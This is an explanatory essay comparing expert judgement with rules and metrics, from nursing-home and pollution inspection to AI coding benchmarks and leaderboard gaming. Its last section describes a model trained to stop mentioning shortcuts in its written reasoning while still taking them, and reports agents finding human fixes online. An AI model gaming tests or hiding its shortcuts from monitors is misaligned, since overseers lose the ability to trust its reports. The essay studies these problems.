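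The researchers arranged for an independent rater to visit 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria at the same time as the government's inspectors. They chose homes to fill quotas for state, size, ownership and the make-up of the inspection team, and only one home refused. The government's team of two or three people spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. The rater, one of two experienced nurses, worked alone, usually stayed longer, and could not discuss the standards with the team. Before comparing notes, the team and the rater each rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required".

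The two sides' total scores had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on how the homes compared. Discussion raised the figure to 0.96. A correlation can hide a difference in strictness, since a rater who scored every home three points lower than the team would still get a perfect 1. But the two sides gave identical ratings for homelike environment in 88% of homes before discussion.

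Raters will often agree by chance when nearly every home passes. If two raters each pass 90% of homes at random, both will pass the same home 81% of the time. But here, fewer than half of homes passed on 12 of the 31 standards, and the two sides agreed about failures as readily as about passes. The raters had also picked harder homes than usual, which met an average of 18 standards, compared with 23 for all homes.

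### The American rulebook

American inspectors had far more detailed instructions. Federal standards numbered over 500 by 1986, and state rules brought the total for most inspectors above a thousand. Braithwaite and Braithwaite collected the few American studies in which two teams had inspected the same homes.

| Homes | Gap between visits | Overlap in the violations cited |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in Wisconsin | About 30 days | 8% of violations cited by either team |
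| 13 in New York and Massachusetts | None | 58% of violations cited by either team |
| 21 in Tennessee | One day | 25% of the first team's citations |

These figures use a different scale from the Australian ones. Suppose two teams check a home against 100 rules and each cites five violations, two of them the same. They share only 25% of the eight violations that either team cited, yet they agree on 94 of the 100 rules. The timing differed too. The American teams agreed most when they visited together, as in the Australian study, so the real gap between the countries is probably smaller than it looks. Repairs between visits explain little of the American disagreement, though, because in Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more problems than the first.

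Some evidence from Wisconsin also suggests that the length of the list matters. Teams of nursing-home professionals there rated nine homes on just 11 criteria, and their ratings largely agreed (a reliability of 0.78). In another 65 homes, scores on this short measure of quality had almost no relation to the number of violations that government inspectors had cited (a correlation of 0.12).

### How more rules gave inspectors more choice

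The American rulebook grew because almost everyone with influence wanted narrower rules. Homes that failed a standard complained that similar homes had passed. Consumer groups and lawyers thought vague standards were unenforceable, legislators thought they let inspectors do too little, and scientists wanted precise protocols. Regulators split one broad standard into two, then each of those into three. Senior officials went along with this, but Pournelle's law would not have predicted that much of the pressure came from outside the bureaucracy, some of it from people who cared a great deal about residents.

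No inspector can keep a thousand rules in mind. Researchers watched 44 American inspections and found that inspectors usually noticed a problem first and then searched for a rule to cite. One inspector said they used 10% of the state's rules repeatedly and most of them never. Teams found violations in their members' own fields, such as pharmacy violations when a team included a pharmacist and nursing violations when it included a nurse. At the end of an inspection, the team leader typically ticked "met" for every remaining rule without reading it.

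Inspectors could also count the same problem once or several times. If staff had wrongly tied a resident to a chair, they might have broken separate rules on restraint, doctors' orders, mobility, freedom of movement and the resident's right to choose. Inspectors might cite only one of these if they thought the home was trying hard, or all of them if they thought badly of it. Legislators had written the rules to limit inspectors' discretion, but there were so many rules that inspectors could reach almost any total they liked.

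Australian inspection teams could discuss all 31 standards in turn. They listed the good and bad evidence on each, went back to collect some if they had none, and had to explain every rating to the home's managers. If the home appealed, a review panel saw their worksheets. The inspectors followed a good deal of procedure, but they kept their discretion, and the procedure made them think about each judgement.

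Narrow rules had other drawbacks. When inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, homes wheeled in residents who were asleep. In Chicago, a sanitary inspector told a home that a man and a woman in adjoining rooms were not allowed to share a toilet. But neither could use it, and moving either would have been upsetting, so he ignored the violation and warned the home that a colleague might not. An inspector who only had to consider what was best for the two residents would not have faced this conflict.

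Some standards also become easier to apply once inspectors stop looking for an objective answer. Two inspectors may never agree on what counts as nice food, but they can ask the residents and agree on whether the residents like it. American officials had been reluctant to set standards for such things because they considered them too subjective. Braithwaite and Braithwaite pointed out that a hotel chain would soon go bankrupt if it considered the pleasantness of its staff too subjective to set standards for.

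In New York, official evaluators attributed poor consistency partly to inspectors who did more than their protocol required. One inspector had watched staff treat a pressure sore and discovered that it was getting worse, though the protocol only required checking the patient's chart. The evaluators counted this as a deviation. Making every inspector follow the same protocol can improve consistency while causing them all to miss the same problem.

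### What the Australian inspectors missed

Inspectors can give consistent ratings that are inaccurate. American inspectors watched nurses hand out medicines and often found that 10% or more of doses involved a mistake. Australian inspectors did not make this check on a first visit, so they agreed with each other partly because none of them found such errors. They rated residents' control of their own money by asking staff and residents about the arrangements and looking at some documents. A team that audited every account might have uncovered fraud, which would have made its rating more accurate but less consistent with other teams' ratings.

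The study also used only two independent raters, both unusually experienced, so it can't show that any two inspectors would agree. The researchers expected a lone rater to reduce agreement by missing things that a team would notice, and when the two sides compared notes, the rater had missed something more often than the team had. A more serious limit is that each rater worked in the same state as the team they were compared with. The researchers' fieldwork suggested that inspectors in different states applied the standards quite differently. Inspectors who train together and talk to each other can come to share an understanding of "homelike" that may differ from the one shared by inspectors elsewhere in the country.

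### After 1997

The Australian regime was in decline before the government replaced it. According to *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite 2007), the regime's founders meant to interpret the standards more strictly as homes improved. By 1994 officials were treating them as minimum standards and taking pride in the growing share of homes that met them. The government intended to inspect every home once a year but struggled to pay for a visit every two years. Many advocacy groups had moved on to other issues, while two rival industry associations competed to be tougher on the inspectors.

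A new government elected in 1996 replaced inspection with accreditation. The new agency assessed homes against 44 expected outcomes, which were still broad, but it paid more attention to documents and management systems. Each home's director of nursing usually suggested which residents to interview. Assessors found compliance more than 99% of the time. In one home, three assessors agreed privately that the standard of care worried them, then reported nothing negative to the managers. Others said supervisors had overruled their findings without explanation. In the first three years, the government withdrew funding from one of about 3,000 homes.

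Compliance had become a target for the regulator itself, whose corporate plan aimed for 94% of homes to be compliant at any time. It reported 98.7%, which included homes that had failed an inspection and later fixed the problems. Inspectors are unlikely to apply any standard faithfully when their employer looks worse each time a home fails.

New scandals followed in the late 1990s and in 2006. In 2019 the regulator's inspectors found that 45 of the 72 homes run by Bupa, the country's largest operator, had failed health and safety standards, and that residents in 22 of them were at serious risk. Sheehy (2019), in *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*, complained that months and years of critical reports and warnings had not made the company act. He blamed the design of "responsive regulation", in which regulators begin with persuasion and move on to penalties only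 if persuasion fails. John Braithwaite, who co-wrote the nursing-home study, had helped to popularise that approach, so the criticism falls partly on him.

These scandals are evidence mainly against weak enforcement. At Bupa, inspectors had applied the standards and found the failures, so vague wording was not the obstacle. But the history is also evidence against relying on broad standards and dialogue alone. Even in its best years, the 1987 regime was short of money, made few unannounced visits and imposed few penalties. It depended on goodwill among officials, homes and advocates, which lasted less than a decade. A precise rule might have lasted longer, because outsiders can tell more easily when a regulator stops applying it. Australia has since added such a rule, requiring homes to provide a minimum number of minutes of care per resident each day.

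### Officials in the field

The nursing-home study measured whether officials agreed, not whether their discretion produced better results. Research on pollution inspectors in Gujarat, India, comes closer to measuring that. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at one group of factories. They assigned the extra visits at random instead of letting officials choose where to go. These factories complied only slightly more than the others.

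When officials chose which factories to inspect, they concentrated on the ones they suspected. Half the factories received less than one visit a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of how officials chose their targets. They calculated that the inspections officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. That figure depends on the model, whereas the disappointing effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment.

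The researchers also concluded that officials had poor information about who was polluting. This is consistent with the first result, because poor judgement can still be much better than none. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 factories pollute heavily and officials can visit 100. Random visits would find about ten heavy polluters. Officials whose hunches were right 30% of the time would find 30, although they would also waste 70 visits and miss 70 heavy polluters. Better monitoring would improve their judgement.

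Private auditors in Gujarat had better information but used it worse. The factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions so, as with the German banks' risk estimates, the people making the judgement gained from getting it wrong. 3ie (2019), which summarises a companion experiment, reports that some auditors systematically understated pollution, with readings clustered just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements, auditors reported more truthfully and factories polluted less.

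*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) compared organisations in Nigeria's civil service, using a survey of management practices and independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects, 38% of which had never started. According to the working-paper version, organisations that gave their officials one standard deviation more autonomy had completion rates 18% higher, while those with one standard deviation more monitoring and incentives had completion rates 14% lower.

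This doesn't prove that autonomy got the projects built, because senior officials may give more freedom to organisations that already work well and monitor the others more closely. Rasul and Rogger's explanation is partly that Nigerian officials juggle many tasks and that incentives reward the wrong ones. They also suggest that the incentives relied on managers' subjective evaluations, which staff can respond to in unhelpful ways, presumably including flattery. If so, officials' discretion over their own work helped, while managers' discretion over other people's rewards did harm.

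Rasul (2017) set out to repeat the comparison in Ghana. Rasul, Rogger and Martin Williams published the results in *Management, Organizational Performance, and Task Clarity* (2021), which covered more than 3,600 tasks in 45 organisations. They reported the same pattern, with autonomy linked to finished work and monitoring to unfinished work. The monitoring link was weaker for tasks that officials could define clearly in advance, and the autonomy link was stronger when it was clear afterwards whether they had completed the task.

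### Aid workers who set their own goals

Foreign aid covers a wider range of conditions, because the same agency may build roads in a stable country and try to reform the courts in a collapsing one. In *The Power of Letting Go*, Honig (2019) summarises the book *Navigation by Judgment*, which analyses more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies in 180 countries over 40 years. In *Penny Wise, Pound Foolish*, an earlier paper from the project, Honig measured each agency's autonomy with surveys and each country's unpredictability with the State Fragility Index.

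Agencies that gave field staff more control performed about as well in unpredictable countries as in stable ones, while tightly controlled agencies performed worse in unpredictable countries. Most of the difference came from work that is hard to measure. Control from headquarters did little harm to a road-building project but harmed projects to improve how a country managed its transport.

In the mid-2000s, the American and British aid agencies tried to improve local government in South Africa. The American agency, USAID, sent trainers to give sessions on set topics, such as managing debt, and counted attendees. It met its targets, but little changed. One municipal manager whose staff had received the training could not remember USAID. The British agency, DFID, placed advisers in municipalities for long periods and let them work out what was needed. DFID's project also fell short of its aims,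 but it achieved enough for the South African government to use it as a model for a national programme.

DFID's advisers also set their own goals and reported on their own performance, so it would have been hard for headquarters to tell a good adviser from a lazy one. The larger dataset has a similar weakness, because Honig's 2014 paper, also called *Navigation by Judgment*, relies on agencies' evaluations of their own projects. An agency could produce the main result by making more allowances for its staff in chaotic places, but not by flattering itself everywhere, since that would make it look better in stable countries too.

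Honig recommends discretion only in some settings. *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2018) lists the risks of giving staff more discretion: local interests may capture them, honest staff may make mistakes, and prejudice can influence more decisions. Honig suggests that tight control works better where success depends on everyone following the same steps, as in baking a cake. Some agencies keep tight control where discretion would work better, because they fear the politicians who fund them and need figures to show that they are succeeding. This matches Porter's argument about distrust and adds evidence that the resulting figures can make the work worse.

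### When formulas beat experts

The best-established evidence against expert discretion comes from psychology. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, combined 136 studies that compared experts with statistical formulas at predicting human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in only 6% to 16%. The formulas also outperformed more experienced experts. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews.

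A formula gives a fact the same weight in every case, whereas an expert may give it less weight when tired, or forget it after hearing a vivid story. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But experts tend to see such exceptions more often than they occur.

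In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. Workers stayed about 15% longer after a company began using the test. But managers who often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available hired workers who left sooner than those hired by other managers from similar applicant pools. Some of these managers may have known something useful that the test missed, but on the whole they seem to have overruled it because they were mistaken or biased.

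The study shows that giving local managers the final decision can waste a useful measure. But how long workers stay is only part of their value, and a manager might reasonably prefer a good worker for six months to a poor one for a year. The study also doesn't cover jobs in which performance is hard to predict from a test.

Experts also disagree more than their employers realise. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company where executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%. At that rate, one underwriter might quote £725 for a policy and another £1,275. Neither the customers nor the underwriters could notice the difference, because only one underwriter normally handled each case.

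The book also describes rules that worked. Before American federal courts adopted sentencing guidelines in the late 1980s, two judges could be expected to differ by 17%, or 4.9 months, in the average sentence they gave. Over the next few years the difference fell to 11%, or 3.9 months. These guidelines were also long and detailed, so the number of rules alone cannot explain why the American nursing-home rules failed. Judges had to work through the guidelines for every defendant and arrive at a sentencing range, whereas nursing-home inspectors could pick a few rules and ignore the rest.

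Many judges thought the sentencing guidelines were unjust because they left out relevant facts. More consistent sentences can still be wrong, as consistent nursing-home ratings can.

### Judging the parts and adding them up

The Australian ratings, which seem to favour judgement, and Grove's results, which seem to count against it, concern different parts of the job. Grove compared ways of combining evidence that had already been collected. The Australian inspectors used their judgement to collect it, by following up a resident's complaint or noticing that a room looked bare. They then rated 31 things separately, and the researchers added up the ratings. The correlation of 0.93 is for that total. Nobody asked the inspectors for a single overall impression, which might have been less consistent.

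An authority can therefore use human judgement and a formula together. Its inspectors could rate the teaching of phonics, the children's writing and the discussion of stories separately, and a fixed formula could combine the ratings with the reading score. It would still take an inspector to notice that a boy was guessing words from the pictures, but she would no longer have to decide afresh at each school how much that mattered.

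This works only for features that somebody anticipated. A school that has just taken in 30 refugee children may need an exception, but Hoffman and colleagues' study of managers shows the danger of making exceptions freely. The authority could allow exceptions but require a written reason for each one and record how it turned out.

### Feedback, interests and trust

People learn to make good judgements when the situation offers reliable clues and they soon find out whether they were right. Kahneman, who doubted expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who admired it and had studied it in firefighters, agreed on those two conditions in a 2009 paper. A pollution inspector who suspects a factory can measure its emissions on arrival, but a manager who turns down an applicant the test rated green never learns how that person would have done. The hiring managers could therefore have overruled the test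 for decades without improving.

However, if an organisation has recorded the outcomes of thousands of similar cases, a statistician can use the same feedback that experts learn from to build a formula that may beat them. Discretion has its clearest advantage where the person on the spot can see results that do not fit into a central record, or where cases vary too much for past ones to be a guide. A DFID adviser could see whether a town's finance office had begun to work better, but there was no national dataset to predict what would fix it. Where nobody can see the results, a crude measure may not work, but there is no good reason to assume that expert judgement does.

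Interests matter as much as skill. Gujarat's auditors could measure pollution accurately, but their clients wanted low readings. Australia's accreditation assessors could recognise bad care but worked for an employer that wanted high compliance. Shared training doesn't protect against this and may make it worse, because people who have learned to agree can also learn to agree on leniency. In the nursing-home study, 93% of directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards, which helped homes and inspectors interpret them the same way. The two sides remained close under accreditation, but few people were left to object when both preferred a pass.

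An official's superior must also be willing to act on the official's judgement without being able to verify it. Honig describes how Ruth Levine, then a director at the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, supervised staff who chose which projects to fund. She asked whether they had thought through the risks and alternatives, not whether she would have made the same choice. For this to work, the supervisor has to know the field and the staff have to tell the truth. A foundation also has fewer outsiders to satisfy than an education authority does.

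Devotion to the mission would help with some of this. An inspector who cares about residents is more likely to follow up a complaint and less likely to try to please a home that might later offer her a job. Braithwaite and colleagues found that the tougher Australian inspectors were also more likely to quit. That would tend to leave the lenient ones behind, much as Pournelle would expect. The tougher inspectors seem to have quit partly out of disappointment with superiors who would not back them up. But in a study of 173 inspectors, those who had worked in the industry or planned to move into it were no more lenient than the rest.

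An authority that wants to give its inspectors discretion could start by checking whether they agree with each other, though very few authorities do this. Braithwaite and Braithwaite knew of almost no such studies for any other kind of inspectorate in any country, and they blamed cost, disruption and the fear that defence lawyers would use the results. Sending a second inspector to 50 of the authority's 400 schools, with orders not to confer with the first, would be expensive but possible. If the two usually agreed, the director would have a better answer for the parent who suspected favouritism, but frequent disagreement would show her that the parent had a point.

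## How AI evaluation turns expert judgement into scores

People improve open-source programs by sending in patches, which are proposed changes to the code. Each program's maintainers, who are experienced programmers, decide which patches to merge. A maintainer's job resembles the school inspector's. She checks that a patch does what it should, but she also considers whether the next programmer will understand it, whether the program already does the same thing elsewhere, and whether the change will cause trouble in two years.

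AI models now write a great many patches. Their developers, customers and rivals want to know whether each new version writes better ones, but no group of maintainers could read everything that every version produces. Developers instead rely on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI models. Getting from the maintainer's question ("is this code good enough to use?") to a decision about a model takes five steps, and each step loses some information.

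| Step | What it discards | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Work with no clear description or known answer | Researchers, who can give every model the same problems |
| Automatic grader | Readability, fit with the rest of the program, the chance to revise | Developers, who can test a new version without waiting for reviewers |
| Single score | Which tasks the model failed, and how badly | Buyers and journalists who want one number |
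| Public ranking | The size of the gaps and the margin of error | Companies near the top |
| Decision | The conditions under which the model earned its score | Managers and officials who must justify a choice |

### How SWE-bench Verified scored patches

From 2024 until early 2026, SWE-bench Verified was the programming benchmark that developers quoted most often. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem was a real bug report or request that a human programmer had already dealt with in one of 12 open-source Python programs. The model received the report and the code from before the fix, and wrote a patch. Software then ran two sets of tests. One set failed on the old code and passed on the human's version. The other passed on both, and checked that the patch hadn't broken anything else. The model never saw the tests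 and got credit only if its patch passed all of them.

Experts were heavily involved, but only before any model was tested. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version of the benchmark, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. After that, a computer could mark the patches. A score of 70% meant that 350 patches had passed, possibly without a human reading any of them.

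The tests were also being used for a new purpose. The original programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion with a maintainer, and had no reason to make them fair to someone who solved the problem differently.

### What maintainers thought of the patches

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model ran in an agent, a program that let it read files, run commands and edit code on its own. Its patches passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated very roughly that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of these four, while the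 original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

Four patches are very few, and the people judging them were not the projects' maintainers. METR (2026) fixed both problems by having four active maintainers of three programs in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the automatic tests. The study mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch.

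The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches. This was partly because of the set-up, since the code was old and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use. But the result also suggests that maintainers, like the insurance underwriters who priced the same risk differently, are less consistent than the people relying on them might assume. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

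Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, and about half the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some only broke the project's conventions or were badly written. Others didn't fix the problem, or broke something the tests didn't cover.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because humans can revise a patch after reviewers comment on it, while the models had only one attempt. METR thinks better instructions might remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025 and well out of date, so the 24-point gap describes the five models tested, not current ones.

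### Why OpenAI abandoned the benchmark

After the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from faults in the problems. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

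Most of the faulty problems had tests that rejected correct answers. One task asked for a diagram-drawing tool to handle a newer Python feature. The tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used another name failed. Another task described one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests checked for three, because the original programmer had fixed all three at once.

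Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and a much higher score would be slightly suspicious, because the easiest way to meet a hidden requirement is to know the answer already. The programs and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce details of some of the original problems or fixes, occasionally word for word. On one task, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning a setting that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and correctly recalled which later version of the program had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. In February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and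 advised other developers to stop too.

METR had found a valid patch wrongly rejected in only one of the 27 problems it checked. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where a bad test is a more likely explanation. As models improve, a fixed number of bad questions accounts for more of the remaining failures, so the benchmark gets worse. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also changed its view. It once described the error rate of *SWE-bench Verified* as relatively low, but its page on the benchmark now carries the label "Flawed".

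OpenAI had recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Human engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, compared with 200 in a review that relied mainly on AI agents. The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little, so that an incomplete fix could pass, perhaps because a missing check is harder to notice than an unjustified one.

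### Writing a maintainer's judgement down in advance

Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent called Devin, tried to build a benchmark that measures whether a program's maintainers would accept a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, working out what they would require of a patch to their own program. They divided these criteria into blockers, which a patch must meet to be accepted, and less important marks of quality, each with a weight. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero; otherwise, it earns the combined weight of the criteria it meets.

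Ordinary tests still check whether the patch works. Other software checks that the patch leaves unrelated files alone, and runs the model's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail. A language model judges qualities such as readability against a written instruction. Another tool adapts the tests to a patch that uses different names, which could have kept correct answers in the `get_annotation` task from being marked wrong.

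In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning in a program through a new function. It used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The user sees the same text, but if somebody later changes the function to save warnings in a file, the file will contain only the first line of each long warning. A test of the program's current behaviour can't detect this problem, but a maintainer would notice it, and one had made it a blocker.

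Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, kept this method but used 55% more programs, larger changes and 43% more blockers. Many criteria now concern thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists elsewhere, the model should fix both. Scores fell sharply from the previous version. The eight models below are shown in the order they ranked on that earlier version.

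| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Percentage points lost since version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 24.6 |

FrontierCode captures much more of a maintainer's judgement than SWE-bench Verified did, but it still fixes that judgement in a grader. To anticipate what models might do, the maintainer who wrote each task tried to cheat the criteria with a lazy patch, then wrote an unusual but valid one to make sure that it passed. Rating the parts separately and adding them up also worked well for the Australian nursing-home inspectors, but they visited every home and could notice a problem that nobody had listed. No maintainer sees the patches that FrontierCode grades,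 so a new kind of fault won't lower a patch's score unless it violates an existing criterion. Repeating METR's study could show how often this happens, if maintainers who had no part in writing the criteria reviewed the patches that passed.

The benchmark's standard also differs from the one working maintainers apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition replaced or altered the solution the project had merged, often because closer review had revealed subtle mistakes. A maintainer with 40 hours to spend on one patch is a better judge than one reviewing it on a weekday evening, but she is judging something slightly different from whether the project would merge it.

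Cognition keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train models on them. Secrecy was one of Manheim's remedies for gaming, and here too it makes outside checks harder. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls organisations that hide some or all of how they test models "private evaluators". OpenAI's engineers could find the bad tests in SWE-bench Verified because anybody could read them. FrontierCode's users have to trust a company that sells a coding agent to decide what good code is. Cognition would have a reason to favour the qualities its own product has, though that isn't evidence of bias.

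Benchmark operators are again using some discretion when they police submissions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, Cognition gives zero to attempts it flags for unfair use of the internet, so someone or something must decide what is unfair. The team at Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, found several cases of cheating on its public ranking. It now requires a full record of every successful attempt and decides case by case whether an organisation that cheated may submit again.

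### What a score is a score of

A single score leaves out a lot of information, even when every mark behind it is right. A model that writes perfect patches for 45% of tasks and useless ones for the rest gets the same FrontierCode score as a model whose patches all clear the blockers but earn only 45% of the marks. A programmer would probably want to supervise the two models differently.

People also tend to claim more for a score than the test supports. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some developers have presented it as evidence of graduate-level reasoning, a claim that would require evidence from other subjects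 and other kinds of problem. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing it is supposed to measure, so the same score can be valid for the narrower claim but not for the broader one.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined construct validity across the field, meaning whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to. They used keywords and a language model to narrow down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, then had 29 experts study the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. About 78% of these papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare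 models.

Some of the weaknesses come from convenience. A researcher who needs mathematics problems can take them from a school competition that bans calculators. Because the examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, the results show little about how a model handles more difficult numbers. The review's percentages are approximate, since its experts agreed only moderately when two of them classified the same paper (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

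Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested benchmark labels by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models similarly, and a benchmark that measures something else should rank them more differently. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge often failed the second requirement, because their rankings were as similar across labels as within them. Safety benchmarks often failed the first, because two with the same safety label could rank the models quite differently.

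The two tests' designers may have meant different things by the same word, so this doesn't prove that either test is bad. But it is a problem for anyone who sees only the label. When Desai and colleagues scored BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, by accuracy, its ranking of models was closer to those of the reasoning tests than to those of the other bias tests. Companies releasing a new model often report no other measure of bias.

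### How to climb a ranking without a better model

Chatbot Arena, for a time the most influential public ranking of AI models, is based entirely on human opinion. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A formula turns the votes into scores. Each vote records which answer won but not why, so a vote for a correct answer counts the same as a vote for a flattering one.

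*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

To measure the effect of this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. On the Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of votes. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model that had performed about equally well in their own tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

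Choosing the best of several scores tends to overstate a model's ability because of random error. Suppose a company enters identical copies of a model, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The higher of two scores will exceed the model's true score by about 6 points on average, and the highest of 27 by about 20. The company could climb several places in the ranking without improving the model. If the versions differ, the company may also pick a better model, but the published score will still tend to be too high.

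Companies whose models appeared more often also collected more of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models whose developers publish their weights (the numbers that make a model work) together received less than 30%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test of similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data did little to improve the model's performance on other tasks.

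Many of these researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena and would benefit from changes to the rules. They disclose this, and other companies could check the experiment with identical copies by repeating it.

### Tests made by the industry they measure

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that such problems are built into how the industry measures itself. The people who design AI tests work under the same competitive pressures as the people who build the models, and often for the same companies. Developers learn what evaluators look for and organise their work around it. Training can then adjust a model to a test, or lead it to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, had to write software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran.

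They also explain why single scores persist despite criticism. Regulators want definite thresholds, politicians want indicators they can interpret, the public wants clear verdicts, and buyers want to compare products. Most of this demand comes from outside the organisations that produce the numbers, as did the pressure on the Army Corps of Engineers to standardise its calculations.

The history of coding benchmarks supports the claim about who does the measuring, because OpenAI, Cognition and Cohere all have products that compete on the scores they published or criticised. But OpenAI also publicly discredited a benchmark it had helped to create, and later the one it had recommended instead, so the history doesn't show that these companies simply protect their interests.

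Gasser and his co-authors go further and write that every metric decays under sufficient pressure. This is hard to test, since anyone can say that a metric that still works hasn't faced enough pressure. They propose that benchmarks should expire unless someone shows that they still work, and that separate bodies should check the tests instead of the models. Those bodies would face pressures of their own, so Gasser and his co-authors want them to keep questioning their own methods too. Experience gives some support to a modest version of the proposal. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were checks of this kind, and both found faults that had gone unnoticed while scores rose.

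### A measure that fails without office politics

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for shortcuts, which are ways to earn credit without doing the task properly. Suppose a developer penalises shortcuts during training but, by mistake, also penalises the model for mentioning them in its reasoning. Before the mistake, the model took shortcuts on 30 of every 100 tasks and mentioned the shortcut in 20 of those cases. Afterwards, it still takes shortcuts on 30 but mentions them in only five.

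Someone who tracked only the written reasoning would report that shortcuts had fallen by 75%, although the model was taking as many as before. The reasoning had been a useful measure until the penalty made it a target, which training could meet by changing what the model wrote instead of what it did. The multitask model predicts something similar for any worker whose employer can reward only what is visible.

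A measure can fail as a target without staff who are devoted to their organisation, whatever part such staff play elsewhere. Nobody in this example wants a promotion, a bigger budget or protection from blame. The model has no career, and the people running the training did not choose the measure. The example's numbers are invented, but agents have found real shortcuts. In several attempts in METR's 2025 study, the agent came across the human programmer's finished patch online, which could have let it pass without solving the problem itself. METR excluded those attempts.

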